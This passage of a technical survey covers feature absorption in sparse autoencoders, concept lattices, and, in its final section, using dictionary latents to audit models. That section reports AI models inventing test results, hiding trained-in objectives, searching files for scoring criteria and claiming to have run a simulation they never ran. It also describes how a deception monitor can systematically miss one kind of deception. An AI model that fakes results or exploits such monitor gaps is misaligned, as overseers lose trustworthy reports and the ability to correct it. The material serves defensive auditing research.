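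A score for a "furniture" latent should penalize a missing activation less on bookends than on chairs. Researchers could collect typicality ratings and report activation coverage separately for typical and borderline members. The dictionary can already express degrees of membership because latents fire at different strengths. But strength alone isn't a reliable measure of typicality, since it may also reflect how prominent the category is in the input.

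Typicality would also complicate the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which adding the "bird" vector can't favour robins over penguins. A direct test would check whether any differences between birds' scores on that vector follow human typicality ratings.

### Atypical or absorbed?

A "bird" latent that doesn't fire on "penguin" might be reporting accurately that the model barely represents penguins as birds. Alternatively, a "penguin" latent might have absorbed the bird direction. Two measurements separate these cases: how much of the bird direction the activation contains, and which latents supply it in the reconstruction. In this invented example, a robin's activation contains the full bird direction and a penguin's only 40% of it:

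| Case | Bird direction in the activation | Supplied by "bird" | Supplied by a narrower latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, represented correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robin, absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Penguin, atypical | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Penguin, atypical and absorbed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Penguin, atypical and dropped | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The case in the last row can occur in a TopK SAE if stronger latents fill all k slots. The reconstruction then lacks the bird direction entirely.

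For the first measurement, a researcher can train a linear probe for "bird" on other birds and then apply it to penguins. If the training set included penguins, the probe could learn to recognise them by some other property. For the second, the researcher multiplies each active latent's strength by the bird component of its decoder direction. If a narrower latent supplies that component, ablations like those for "short" would show whether the model uses it.

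The pattern across the whole category also helps distinguish typicality from absorption. Typicality predicts that a "bird" latent will activate weakly on penguins and ostriches, whether or not they have latents of their own. Absorption predicts gaps wherever a narrower latent exists, which could include a bird as typical as a robin. If the "bird" latent fires on penguins but not on robins, absorption is therefore the more likely explanation.

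The usual absorption tests can't make this distinction because they use first letters. "Short" is as much an S-word as any other, so atypicality can't explain a missing activation. First letters are therefore good for isolating absorption, but these tests don't show how many of the missing activations in natural categories are caused by it.

Atypicality may also explain why Sakata and colleagues' method classed dolphins as fish. A dolphin has the shape and habitat of a fish, and people would call it an atypical mammal for the same reasons. Absorption can't be the cause, because the method reads the model's activations without an SAE.

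## Concept lattices: computing a hierarchy from a flat dictionary

Formal concept analysis can also compute a hierarchy from a flat dictionary after training, without changing its latents. Rudolf Wille introduced the method in 1982 and later wrote a textbook on it with Bernhard Ganter. It takes a table of which objects have which attributes, finds every category that the attributes can define, and orders the categories from broad to narrow. A category can have several parents, which most of the SAEs trained to hold a hierarchy don't allow. But the order comes entirely from the table, so errors in when the latents fire also distort the hierarchy.

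### From a table to a lattice

The table is called a formal context. This one has four objects and four attributes:

| | feathers | wings | flies | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| penguin | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| bat | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| trout | | | | ✓ |

Two derivation maps connect the rows and columns. For a set of objects $A$, the set $A'$ contains the attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes $B$, the set $B'$ contains the objects that have all of them:

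$$A' = \{m : \text{every object in } A \text{ has } m\} \qquad B' = \{g : g \text{ has every attribute in } B\}$$

Applying one map and then the other gives the closure of a set. For example, the penguin and the bat share only wings, and the only other animal with wings is the sparrow, so the closure of the set containing the penguin and the bat adds the sparrow. Any combination of these attributes that covers penguins and bats also covers sparrows. Taking the closure again changes nothing.

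A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$. The objects $A$ are its extent and the attributes $B$ are its intent. Belohlavek and Trnecka (2013), in *From-Below Approximations in Boolean Matrix Factorization*, describe formal concepts as maximal rectangles. If we reorder the rows and columns to bring a concept's objects and attributes together, they form a solid block of ticks, and adding another row or column would bring in a blank. The animal table has eight formal concepts:

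| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| sparrow, penguin, bat, trout | (nothing shared) |
| sparrow, penguin, bat | wings |
| sparrow, penguin | feathers, wings |
| sparrow, bat | wings, flies |
| penguin, trout | swims |
| sparrow | feathers, wings, flies |
| penguin | feathers, wings, swims |
| (no objects) | feathers, wings, flies, swims |

One concept is below another if its extent lies inside the other's. The concepts ordered this way form the concept lattice. The sparrow's concept is directly below two others, feathered animals and flying animals, neither of which includes the other.

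Any two concepts in a lattice have a meet, the broadest concept below both, and a join, the narrowest concept above both. The meet's extent is the intersection of the two extents, so the meet of feathered animals and swimmers contains only the penguin. The join's intent is the intersection of the two intents. Feathered animals and flying animals share only wings, so their join is winged animals.

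The lattice also determines which rules hold in the table. "Feathered things have wings" is true here, but "winged things fly" is false because the penguin has wings and doesn't fly.

### What absorption does to the lattice

Now suppose that the attributes are latents, and that a separate "penguin" latent has absorbed the wings direction. The "wings" latent then doesn't fire on the penguin, so the table loses one tick:

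| | Original table | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Formal concepts | 8 | 7 |
| Objects with wings | sparrow, penguin, bat | sparrow, bat |
| "Feathered things have wings" | true | false |
| "Winged things fly" | false | true |

Absorption has removed a true rule and created a false one. "Wings" and "flies" now apply to the same animals, so the lattice can't distinguish them and the concept of winged animals disappears. The new lattice is still mathematically valid, so nothing in it indicates an error. Adding a column for the "penguin" latent wouldn't help, because its only tick would be in the penguin's row and nothing would connect it to "wings".

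The missing information is still in the penguin latent's decoder direction. One possible repair is to tick "wings" whenever the active latents together supply enough of the wings direction. This would restore the penguin's tick, but it would also add false ticks wherever unrelated latents overlap with that direction.

### Which concepts can latents pick out?

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, whose set definition of absorption appeared earlier, applies this method to SAEs. In it, Zhang, Lin and colleagues use inputs as objects and latents as attributes, with a tick wherever a latent fires. The derivation maps become $f(A)$, the latents that fire on every input in $A$, and $g(M)$, the inputs on which every latent in $M$ fires. They satisfy

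$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A)$$

because each side means that every latent in $M$ fires on every input in $A$. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection. A larger set of inputs can only have fewer latents in common, and a larger set of latents can only have fewer inputs in common.

A dictionary can express a human category $C$ by combining latents exactly when at least one latent fires on all of $C$ and the closure $g(f(C))$ equals $C$. In the animal table, birds meet both conditions. A category containing only penguins and bats fails the second because its closure also includes sparrows.

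A related question is whether suitable latents could exist at all. A latent in a plain ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary. Let $D$ be all the inputs outside $C$, and let $\mathrm{Conv}$ denote the convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set of points and every straight line between them. With a bar for a set together with its limit points, the conditions are

$$\text{one latent: } \ \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{several latents: } \ \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

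Suppose a model represents temperature along a line, with cold at 1, warm at 2 and hot at 3. One latent can separate "hot" from the rest. "Warm" takes two latents because it lies between the others. One fires above 1.5, on warm and hot inputs, and the other fires below 2.5, on cold and warm inputs, so both fire only when the input is warm. No set of ReLU latents can pick out "cold or hot" by all firing together, because the region where they all fire is convex, and any convex region that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2.

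TopK latents aren't limited in this way, because whether one is active also depends on the other latents' scores. Suppose three latents have scores of 1, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$, and the two with the largest scores are active. The latent with the constant score is active at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, but not at $x = 0$, where both of the others score 2.

Combining latents also increases the number of categories a dictionary can express. With 100 latents and at most two per category, there are 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 possible combinations, though some may pick out the same inputs or no inputs. These results assume we can choose the dictionary's encoder freely, so they may not hold for a trained dictionary.

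The lattice combines latents only by intersection, which limits what it can recover after feature splitting. If separate latents for "l" and "L" have replaced a general latent for the letter, their intersection is empty or nearly empty, and no intersection of latents equals their union. The narrowest category in the lattice that contains both may be much too broad. In one TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the smallest latent region containing 90% of a letter's fragments was typically 11 times as large as the fragments together.

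### Hierarchies that come from geometry

Zhang, Lin and colleagues first tested combinations of latents on artificial clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. With a TopK SAE, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. On real images and restaurant reviews, combining several ReLU latents scored better than using one for 13 of 15 categories. But across both ReLU and TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent scored best for 12 of the 15.

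In another experiment, the lattice showed some clusters as parents of others, although the clusters overlapped without any hierarchy. The region assigned to an inner cluster covered 92–95% of its outer neighbour, while the outer cluster's region covered 70–73% of the inner one. So the positions of the clusters and the encoder's boundaries can produce a one-way relation between firing patterns, even when neither category is a kind of the other.

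### Letters, weekdays and news agencies

The researchers then applied the method to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens from the first-letter task. Exact closure was of little use because latents rarely fire on every member of a category. It left the broader category without a usable latent in 96% of the nested pairs they examined.

They relaxed the requirement to 70% of a category's members and matched each category to the most selective latent that met it. Intersecting all such latents, as the classical method does, worked badly because the intersection loses every member that any one of them misses. The intersection contained less than 70% of a letter's tokens for 84% of letters in TopK SAEs and 99% in ReLU SAEs.

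The next table shows how often the latent for a narrower category was contained in the latent for the broader one. The random subsets are controls of the same size as the real subcategories.

| Narrower category in broader category | Nested | Same latent for both | Not nested | No latent for the broader one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in a letter ("st" in "s") | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
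| Random subset of a letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in a group (weekdays in time) | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random subset of a group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| All 58,104 comparisons, without controls | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

Fewer than 1% of the comparisons were nested the wrong way round. The 0.8% figure makes the result look worse than it was in one respect. When the broader category had a latent, that latent usually still fired on at least 70% of the narrower category, and did so for 96% of prefixes. Mostly, the method failed to find a separate latent for the narrower category that fired only where the broader category's latent also fired.

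Part of the reason is that the latents don't match human categories. The latent chosen for a letter matched it closely in only 5% of cases. More often it responded to the letter anywhere near the start of a token, so a "b" latent also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A token starting with "tw" therefore belongs under both T and W. In one SAE, the most selective match for "tw" was the latent for W, though a person would put the prefix under T. This looks more like a case of two parents, as with the sparrow, than a random error.

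Starting from the latents gave better results. The researchers linked each latent to the most selective broader latent that contained at least 70% of its tokens. A language model then wrote rules for both latents, and the researchers used held-out tokens to check whether the narrower one was a kind of the broader one.

| Share of tokens that activate the broader latent | Links that passed |
|---|---|
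| Under 1% | 70% |
| 1–10% | 32% |
| Over 10% | 3% |

For example, latents for Reuters and CNN were correctly placed under one for news media. These percentages come from only 37 to 40 pairs per row, but no control pair passed when the broader latent was replaced with another of the same size. The links under 1% could be useful. But 87% of the narrower latents had a broader latent in the bottom group, so most links in the full lattice mean little.

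The meet of two latents, the set of tokens that activate both, sometimes revealed a category that had no latent of its own. For example, the tokens that activated both a latent for ancient peoples and places and a latent for outdated things included "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". A short rule described the shared tokens well for 37 of 120 pairs of latents that fired together unusually often. The language model found no pattern for six pairs, including one that fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

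### A different view of absorption

In the same SAEs, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 latents that supplied a letter's direction when the main latent for that letter was inactive. None of these latents was below the main latent in the lattice, so the researchers conclude that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's concepts rather than a child concept inside its parent.

The absence of nesting is weak evidence for this, because absorption removes the joint firing that would place the child below the parent. Stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens activating these latents didn't start with the letter. In one SAE, the S latent missed 682 tokens, and a single other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", so it wasn't a subcategory of words starting with S. Chanin and colleagues' latent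 for "short" fits the original account better, since the variants that activated it all start with S.

A looser sparsity limit restored the nesting but made the parents less accurate. These figures are for TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents:

| L0 | How often the parent fires when a child does | Share of the parent's activations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% |
| 160 | 91% | 42% |
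| 640 | 99% | 16% |

At an L0 of 640, the parent fires on almost every child but also on many other letters, so its near-perfect coverage isn't evidence of a real hierarchy.

TopK SAEs may allow a simpler repair. On tokens where only a child latent fired, the parent often had a positive score but was not among the top $k$. At $k = 20$, the parent's score was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. Building the table from all positive scores before the TopK cut-off might therefore restore many missing ticks, though it would also add false ones.

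### Xiong's lattice hypothesis

A lattice doesn't have to be built from an SAE's latents. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses attribute directions fitted to labelled examples, much like linear probes. An object with vector $v_g$ has attribute $m$ if

$$v_g \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$$

where $d_m$ is the attribute's direction and $\tau_m$ is a threshold. Each attribute therefore defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and a concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. Because the directions don't come from a sparse dictionary, SAE absorption can't affect them.

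Xiong proves that this construction always produces a concept lattice. But any table of objects and attributes produces one, even a table made from random vectors and arbitrary thresholds, so the theorem is not evidence about language models specifically. Such evidence requires checking whether the resulting table and order match meaningful categories.

To test this, Xiong took five parts of WordNet, one of which covered 7,342 kinds of animal. Xiong used GPT-4o to generate attributes for each part and label which objects had them. The animal part used 100 attributes, such as "has fur" and "can fly". Directions fitted to these labels recovered the table of objects and attributes with F1 scores between 69.7 and 83.2 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Random directions scored between 45 and 50.

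The second test was whether the attributes could predict WordNet's is-a links. If $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the strengths of attribute $m$ for concepts $A$ and $B$, Xiong scores the claim "$A$ is a $B$" as

$$\frac{\sum_m \varphi(b_m)\,\sigma(a_m)}{\sum_m \varphi(b_m)}, \qquad \varphi(x) = \ln(1 + e^x), \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The score gives the most weight to the attributes that are strongest for $B$, and it rises if $A$ has them too. The table gives F1 scores for this method and, in parentheses, for a simpler baseline based on average vectors.

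| Model | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 77.1 (66.7) | 70.4 (63.8) | 75.4 (55.7) | 68.3 (59.1) | 69.6 (56.8) |
| Gemma 7B | 75.1 (63.4) | 71.4 (60.9) | 75.6 (50.6) | 65.6 (55.6) | 66.4 (53.4) |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 (64.9) | 57.1 (60.5) | 62.0 (54.8) | 61.8 (55.0) | 61.1 (52.6) |

The attribute method does better in 14 of the 15 cases, with Mistral on plants as the exception. The scores can be used to rank pairs but not as degrees of inclusion. Xiong scales each concept's vector of strengths to length 1, so with 100 attributes a typical strength is 0.1. If half the strengths are 0.1 and half are −0.1, a concept scores 0.502 for inclusion in itself and 0.498 for inclusion in its exact opposite.

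The dependence on GPT-4o is a more serious limitation. The first test measures how well a model's vectors match GPT-4o's labels, so any errors in those labels count as correct. The second test has an independent target, WordNet's links, but GPT-4o's labels may already contain much of the taxonomy. If GPT-4o labels every breed of dog as barking and having fur, directions fitted to those labels will help group dogs together. Predicting the links from GPT-4o's labels alone would show how much the tested models contribute.

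WordNet is also a poor test of whether a method can find concepts with several parents. A tree of 7,342 animals would have 7,341 links, and Xiong's animal data have 7,473, so at most 132 links go beyond a tree. The F1 scores therefore mostly measure how well the method recovers a hierarchy that is nearly a tree.

### A mismatch in the formulas

Xiong defines the meet of two concepts as the region that satisfies all the attributes of both, which means taking the *union* of their attribute sets. This is the standard definition. But in the version for graded attributes, the meet has the *smaller* of the two strengths for each attribute, and the join has the larger. For attributes that are simply present or absent, this reverses the two operations:

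| | feathers | wings | swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| swimmer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| larger value of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| smaller value of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The meet of "bird" and "swimmer" should be a swimming bird, such as a penguin, which has all three attributes. Taking the larger values gives that result, whereas taking the smaller values leaves no required attributes, so the result describes everything. Xiong's own proof also treats the join as keeping only the attributes that both concepts share.

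The two graded formulas therefore appear to be swapped. Taking the smaller value is correct for the *objects* in two overlapping categories, which may be the source of the error. An object belongs to both categories only as much as it belongs to the one it fits less well. The published examples fit the definition better than the graded formulas do. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gives "predator" and "animal", and the meet gives "hound" and "beagle", although "beagle" is a poor meet because a beagle isn't a wolf. The code may therefore differ from the printed formulas.

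The mismatch makes Xiong's ranking test for meets and joins hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the F1 scores for is-a links, because those scores don't use meets or joins.

### Size, noise and thresholds

A lattice can be far larger than its table. If each of 30 objects lacks a different one of 30 attributes, every subset of the attributes is the intent of some concept, so the lattice has $2^{30}$ concepts, more than a billion. Sparsity limits this growth but doesn't remove the problem, since if 50 latents are active on a single input, they have about $10^{15}$ subsets.

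Exact rules are also fragile. If a "wings" latent fires on 999 feathered animals and misses one, the rule "feathered things have wings" is false. Requiring a rule to hold in only 70% of cases fixes this, but the resulting relation may not be transitive, so it doesn't guarantee a lattice. Suppose a collection contains 100 birds, of which 80 fly and ten are penguins. A 70% rule places penguins under birds and birds under flying animals, although no penguin flies. People's judgements about car seats and furniture are intransitive in the same way.

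The lattice also depends on the activation cut-off for a tick. A cut-off of zero includes weak, accidental firing, while a higher one removes real but faint cases. Raising the cut-off removes ticks, which can create new concepts as well as delete old ones.

Several methods reduce these problems:

- An iceberg lattice keeps only concepts with enough objects. Requiring at least two of the four animals leaves five of the eight concepts. The same rule would delete rare categories from a model's lattice, however important they were.
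- Stability measures how much a concept depends on particular objects. It is the share of all subsets of the extent that have exactly the concept's intent in common. For winged animals, this is true of two subsets out of eight, and both include the penguin, so the stability is 25%. For flying animals it is 50%.
- A fuzzy context replaces ticks with degrees between 0 and 1, so a weak activation can count for less without disappearing.

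None of these methods repairs absorption, because the errors it causes are systematic. Suppose the table contains 100 photographs of each animal and the "wings" latent doesn't fire on any of the penguins. The false rule "winged things fly" then has 200 supporting photographs and no exceptions, and the concept behind it has a stability of almost 100%. Under soft absorption, when "wings" still fires weakly on penguins, a fuzzy context can preserve some of the rule about feathers and wings. If the latent doesn't fire on them at all, its degree is zero and the fuzzy context doesn't help.

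Another way to choose among concepts comes from psychology. *Basic Level in Formal Concept Analysis* (Belohlavek and Trnecka, 2013) turns psychologists' accounts of the basic level into measures for selecting formal concepts, much as category utility is used to select ordinary categories. A later study, *Basic level of concepts in formal concept analysis 1*, formalises Rosch's original account and reports that the selected concepts are natural and interesting. Such a measure would shorten a list for a human reader, but would tend to leave out the most general concepts, which are also the ones absorption damages.

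### Formal concepts as the best factors

Instead of listing every concept, we can look for the fewest that reproduce the table. This is Boolean matrix factorisation. It splits a table $I$ into a matrix $P$, which says which factors apply to each object, and a matrix $Q$, which says which attributes each factor brings:

$$I_{ij} = \max_l \, \min(P_{il},\, Q_{lj})$$

An object has an attribute if at least one of its factors brings it. The structure resembles an SAE's, with $P$ in the role of the latents' activations and $Q$ in the role of the decoder. Three factors reproduce the animal table exactly:

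| Factor | Applies to | Attributes it brings |
|---|---|---|
| birds | sparrow, penguin | feathers, wings |
| flying animals | sparrow, bat | wings, flies |
| swimmers | penguin, trout | swims |

At least three factors are necessary, because any factor that covered two of the sparrow's feathers, the bat's flight and the trout's swimming would add a false tick, such as feathers for the bat.

All three factors are formal concepts. Belohlavek and Vychodil proved in *Discovery of optimal factors in binary data via a novel method* (2010) that using only formal concepts never increases the minimum number of factors needed for an exact factorisation. This is because every factor in an exact factorisation is a rectangle of ticks, and every such rectangle lies inside a maximal one, which is a formal concept. Replacing each factor with its maximal rectangle still covers every tick and adds no false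 ones.

Belohlavek and Trnecka extend the result to approximations that may miss ticks but never add false ones. They favour such approximations because later factors can fill in a missing tick but can't remove a false one. Finding the smallest set of factors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes an approximate algorithm that avoids computing the whole lattice first.

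The proof also explains why a sparse autoencoder doesn't arrive at the same factors. Suppose one input has only the parent feature and another has both parent and child. An absorbing dictionary applies its parent factor only to the first input, although we could extend that rectangle to the second. In Boolean factorisation, the extension adds no penalty because the objective is to minimise the *total number* of factors. It also adds no error because an attribute supplied twice still counts once, so the sparrow can get wings from two factors. In an SAE, the extension raises the loss because contributions add up and the sparsity penalty applies to every latent *active on an input*.

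Running Boolean factorisation on a trained SAE's firing table doesn't reverse this choice. The damaged animal table also has an exact three-factor factorisation, in which the penguin has feathers but no wings.

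## What this means for auditing a model

If a latent misses part of its category, any hierarchy computed from the dictionary inherits the error. The error also matters if an auditor is relying on that latent to catch harmful behaviour. How much it matters then depends on whether the auditor already knows what to look for.

### Discovery and detection

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses of SAEs. One is acting on a known concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs. The other is discovering unknown concepts, such as finding out what makes news headlines popular. They argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones.

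The negative results they review all concern known concepts. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. An SAE starts at a disadvantage in such tests because its reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the original activation.

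In the main example of discovery, an SAE supplied a long list of candidate concepts, a selection step kept the latents that predicted clicks on headlines, and a language model named them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. A similar analysis of the human ratings used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection, because researchers can check a discovery without it. If a "protest" latent fires on only half the headlines about protests, a researcher can still use it to notice that such headlines may get more clicks, then label all the headlines and test the idea. When the latent is used as a detector, there is no later check to catch the headlines it misses.

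Feature splitting can even help auditors discover what a model is doing. When a language model wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", a "rabbit" latent was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A general "animal" latent would have left this unclear.

Auditing for deception falls between the two uses because the auditor knows the parent concept but may not know all its children. Absorption affects exactly those cases.

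### A monitor that misses one kind

In an invented test, an auditor has 1,000 transcripts of a model at work, of which 100 are deceptive. A "deception" latent fires on 92 of these:

| Kind of deception | Transcripts | "Deception" latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 60 | 60 |
| Misleading omissions | 32 | 32 |
| Invented test results | 8 | 0 |

On the other eight, two narrower latents carry the deception direction. One responds to test logs and the other to made-up measurements.

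A latent that missed 8% of cases at random would have the same 92% recall but would be a much better monitor. If a model invented test results three times, the chance of that latent missing all three would be 0.08³, or about 1 in 2,000. The absorbed latent misses every invented test result, so its chance of missing all three is 100%, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

The gap could also grow if developers retrain a model whenever the monitor flags it. Retraining would reduce false statements and omissions but wouldn't discourage the model from inventing results. The monitor would then show an improvement even if the model had only switched to inventing results.

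### Finding the gap

An auditor with labelled transcripts could look for such a gap as follows:

1. Find the latents that fire on most of the deceptive transcripts and few of the honest ones. Requiring a latent to fire on *every* deceptive transcript, as an exact concept lattice does, would discard the "deception" latent here.
2. Collect the exceptions, the deceptive transcripts on which the best latent doesn't fire, and read them. Here all eight contain invented test results.
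3. List the latents that fire on the exceptions much more often than on other transcripts.
4. Check that those latents carry the deception direction, and use ablations to see whether the model uses it.

The last step is necessary because there are only eight exceptions. Suppose the "test log" latent fires on five of them and on 2% of all transcripts. If 65,000 latents each fired on a random 2% of transcripts, we'd expect only about 0.01 of them to fire on five or more of the eight exceptions, so this latent is a strong lead. The "made-up measurements" latent fires on the other three exceptions and on 0.8% of all transcripts. We'd expect about two of 65,000 latents that rare to fire on three or more exceptions by chance, so this match could easily be a coincidence.

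Once the auditor has confirmed both latents, the simplest repair is to flag a transcript when any of the three fires. The narrow latents also fire on honest transcripts, since most test logs are real:

| Latents in the monitor | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deception" | 92 | 18 | 92% | 84% |
| "deception", "made-up measurements" | 95 | 23 | 95% | 81% |
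| "deception", "test log" | 97 | 33 | 97% | 75% |
| all three | 100 | 38 | 100% | 72% |

Losing 12 points of precision to close the gap looks acceptable on a test set, where deception is probably much more common than in ordinary use. If a million transcripts included the same 100 deceptive ones, the original monitor would raise about 20,000 false alarms and the combined one about 42,000. Reviewers would have to check about 22,000 more transcripts to catch eight more deceptive ones.

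A dictionary with recorded links could shorten this search by listing the narrower latents under "deception". But the auditor would still have to check the links, and would need labelled examples of the kind of deception the latent misses. Without examples of invented test results, the latent would score 100% even though it misses them.

### How a linear probe compares

A linear probe for deception could avoid both the gap and the extra false alarms. Absorption leaves the deception direction in the model's activations, so a probe that reads it would flag all eight transcripts without flagging every test log. An auditor can check whether the probe generalises by training it only on false statements and omissions, then testing it on invented results.

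The auditor can also run the probe on unlabelled transcripts and read those where the probe's score is high but the "deception" latent is inactive. This might reveal a kind of deception that the latent misses and nobody had labelled.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a real comparison, using harmful requests instead of deception. They trained detectors on Gemma 2 9B's activations and tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with such requests. They also made harmless tasks look harmful, for example by asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

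On the new data, the linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 for ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A weighted combination of about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

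Absorption might explain part of this, since "harmful request" is a broad category with many narrower kinds, but it can't explain all of it. An absorbing dictionary keeps the parent's direction in its reconstruction, so a linear probe trained on the reconstruction should still work. But such a probe scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE's reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents.

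The SAE did help the researchers find misleading clues in the training data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a latent that seemed to detect question marks was among those that best separated the two training sets. The researchers removed this and similar clues, which probably improved the linear probe too. They think they could have found the clues without an SAE, given more time.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

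In Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective exercise, a team used SAE latents to identify a model's secret objective. This was a discovery task because the auditors didn't know the objective in advance. Any latent that led them to it was useful, even if it fired on only some of the relevant cases. But the exercise also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. Auditors have the model write the user's next message, which can reveal things the model learned in training to hide when it answers as an assistant.

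SAEs did less well in a larger comparison. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

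The way the SAE tool selected its evidence may have contributed. It recorded the 50 strongest latents at each token of 50 generic prompts, then kept only positions where a language model judged that the active latents shared a theme. A behaviour that appears only in specific situations might not activate its latent on generic prompts. If it did, the filter could still discard that position because the other active latents didn't share a theme with it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often didn't help the agent even when they exposed useful evidence, because it sometimes ignored the tools or couldn't separate the evidence from noise. A more capable agent might make better use of SAEs.

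Another approach is to narrow the list to what is unusual about a model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on four reference models together. For a new model, they fit a linear map that predicts its activations from the reference models' latents on the same text. A second SAE then learns only from the remainder:

$$r = h - D z$$

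Here $h$ is the new model's activation, $z$ the reference latents' activations and $D$ the fitted map. Wu and Che planted three odd objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand. The second SAE's top-ranked latent matched the planted objective in all six runs. On Mistral, they also tested an ordinary SAE and a dictionary shared with one other model, but neither achieved this result. Intervening on the second SAE's latents also stopped the planted behaviour completely.

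These objectives suited the method because no reference model had them. If all the models shared a fault, such as a tendency to flatter, the reference latents would account for it, so an auditor would have to look for it among those latents rather than in the remainder.

### Dictionaries in system cards

Developers also use feature dictionaries to examine their own models before release. Anthropic's February 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE latents among its methods. Its April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger system. Anthropic chose latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and added latents that its researchers had noticed while reading transcripts. It then flagged training transcripts on which a latent's strongest activation reached the top 1% of a comparison set. A language model sorted the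 flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

A "strategic manipulation" latent flagged one transcript in which the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score. The system thus uses known concepts to find unexpected episodes. The later stages can remove false alarms, such as a latent firing because the model is reading a story about deception, but they can't restore a transcript that no latent flagged. Soft absorption could also cause misses, because a weakened latent might be active on a deceptive transcript without reaching the top 1%. Anthropic states that it never used these activations directly as a training signal, which avoids rewarding a model for behaviour that the latents miss.

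By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described an audit that used a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported the outcome of a simulation it had never run. The explanations of its activations at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A sentence like this can state who did what, which a list of active latents can't. But Anthropic had warned in April that a similar tool could make up details.

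None of these procedures arranges latents in a hierarchy. Anthropic's list of concerning concepts comes closest to grouping latents by hand. Anthropic's automatic grouping applies to transcripts rather than latents, and the *AuditBench* filter checks only whether latents active on the same token share a theme. These audits therefore provide no evidence on whether the hierarchical designs would help.

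### Can single steps reveal a harmful plan?

A harmful plan can consist of ordinary steps. A model might have good reasons to open a password file, write a report and send an email. The plan is harmful if the model puts the password in the email, but latents for the three steps could fire the same way whether or not it does. The binding problem described for cups and handles therefore also applies to actions.

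Combining step detectors also involves a trade-off. Suppose that each of three latents fires on 92% of harmful plans and 10% of honest transcripts, independently of the others:

| Rule | Harmful plans flagged | Honest transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| all three steps | 78% | 0.1% |
| any two steps | 98% | 2.8% |

The false-alarm figures are too low, because the steps of an honest job tend to occur together too. If absorption hides one way of carrying out a step, the first rule misses every plan that carries out the step that way.

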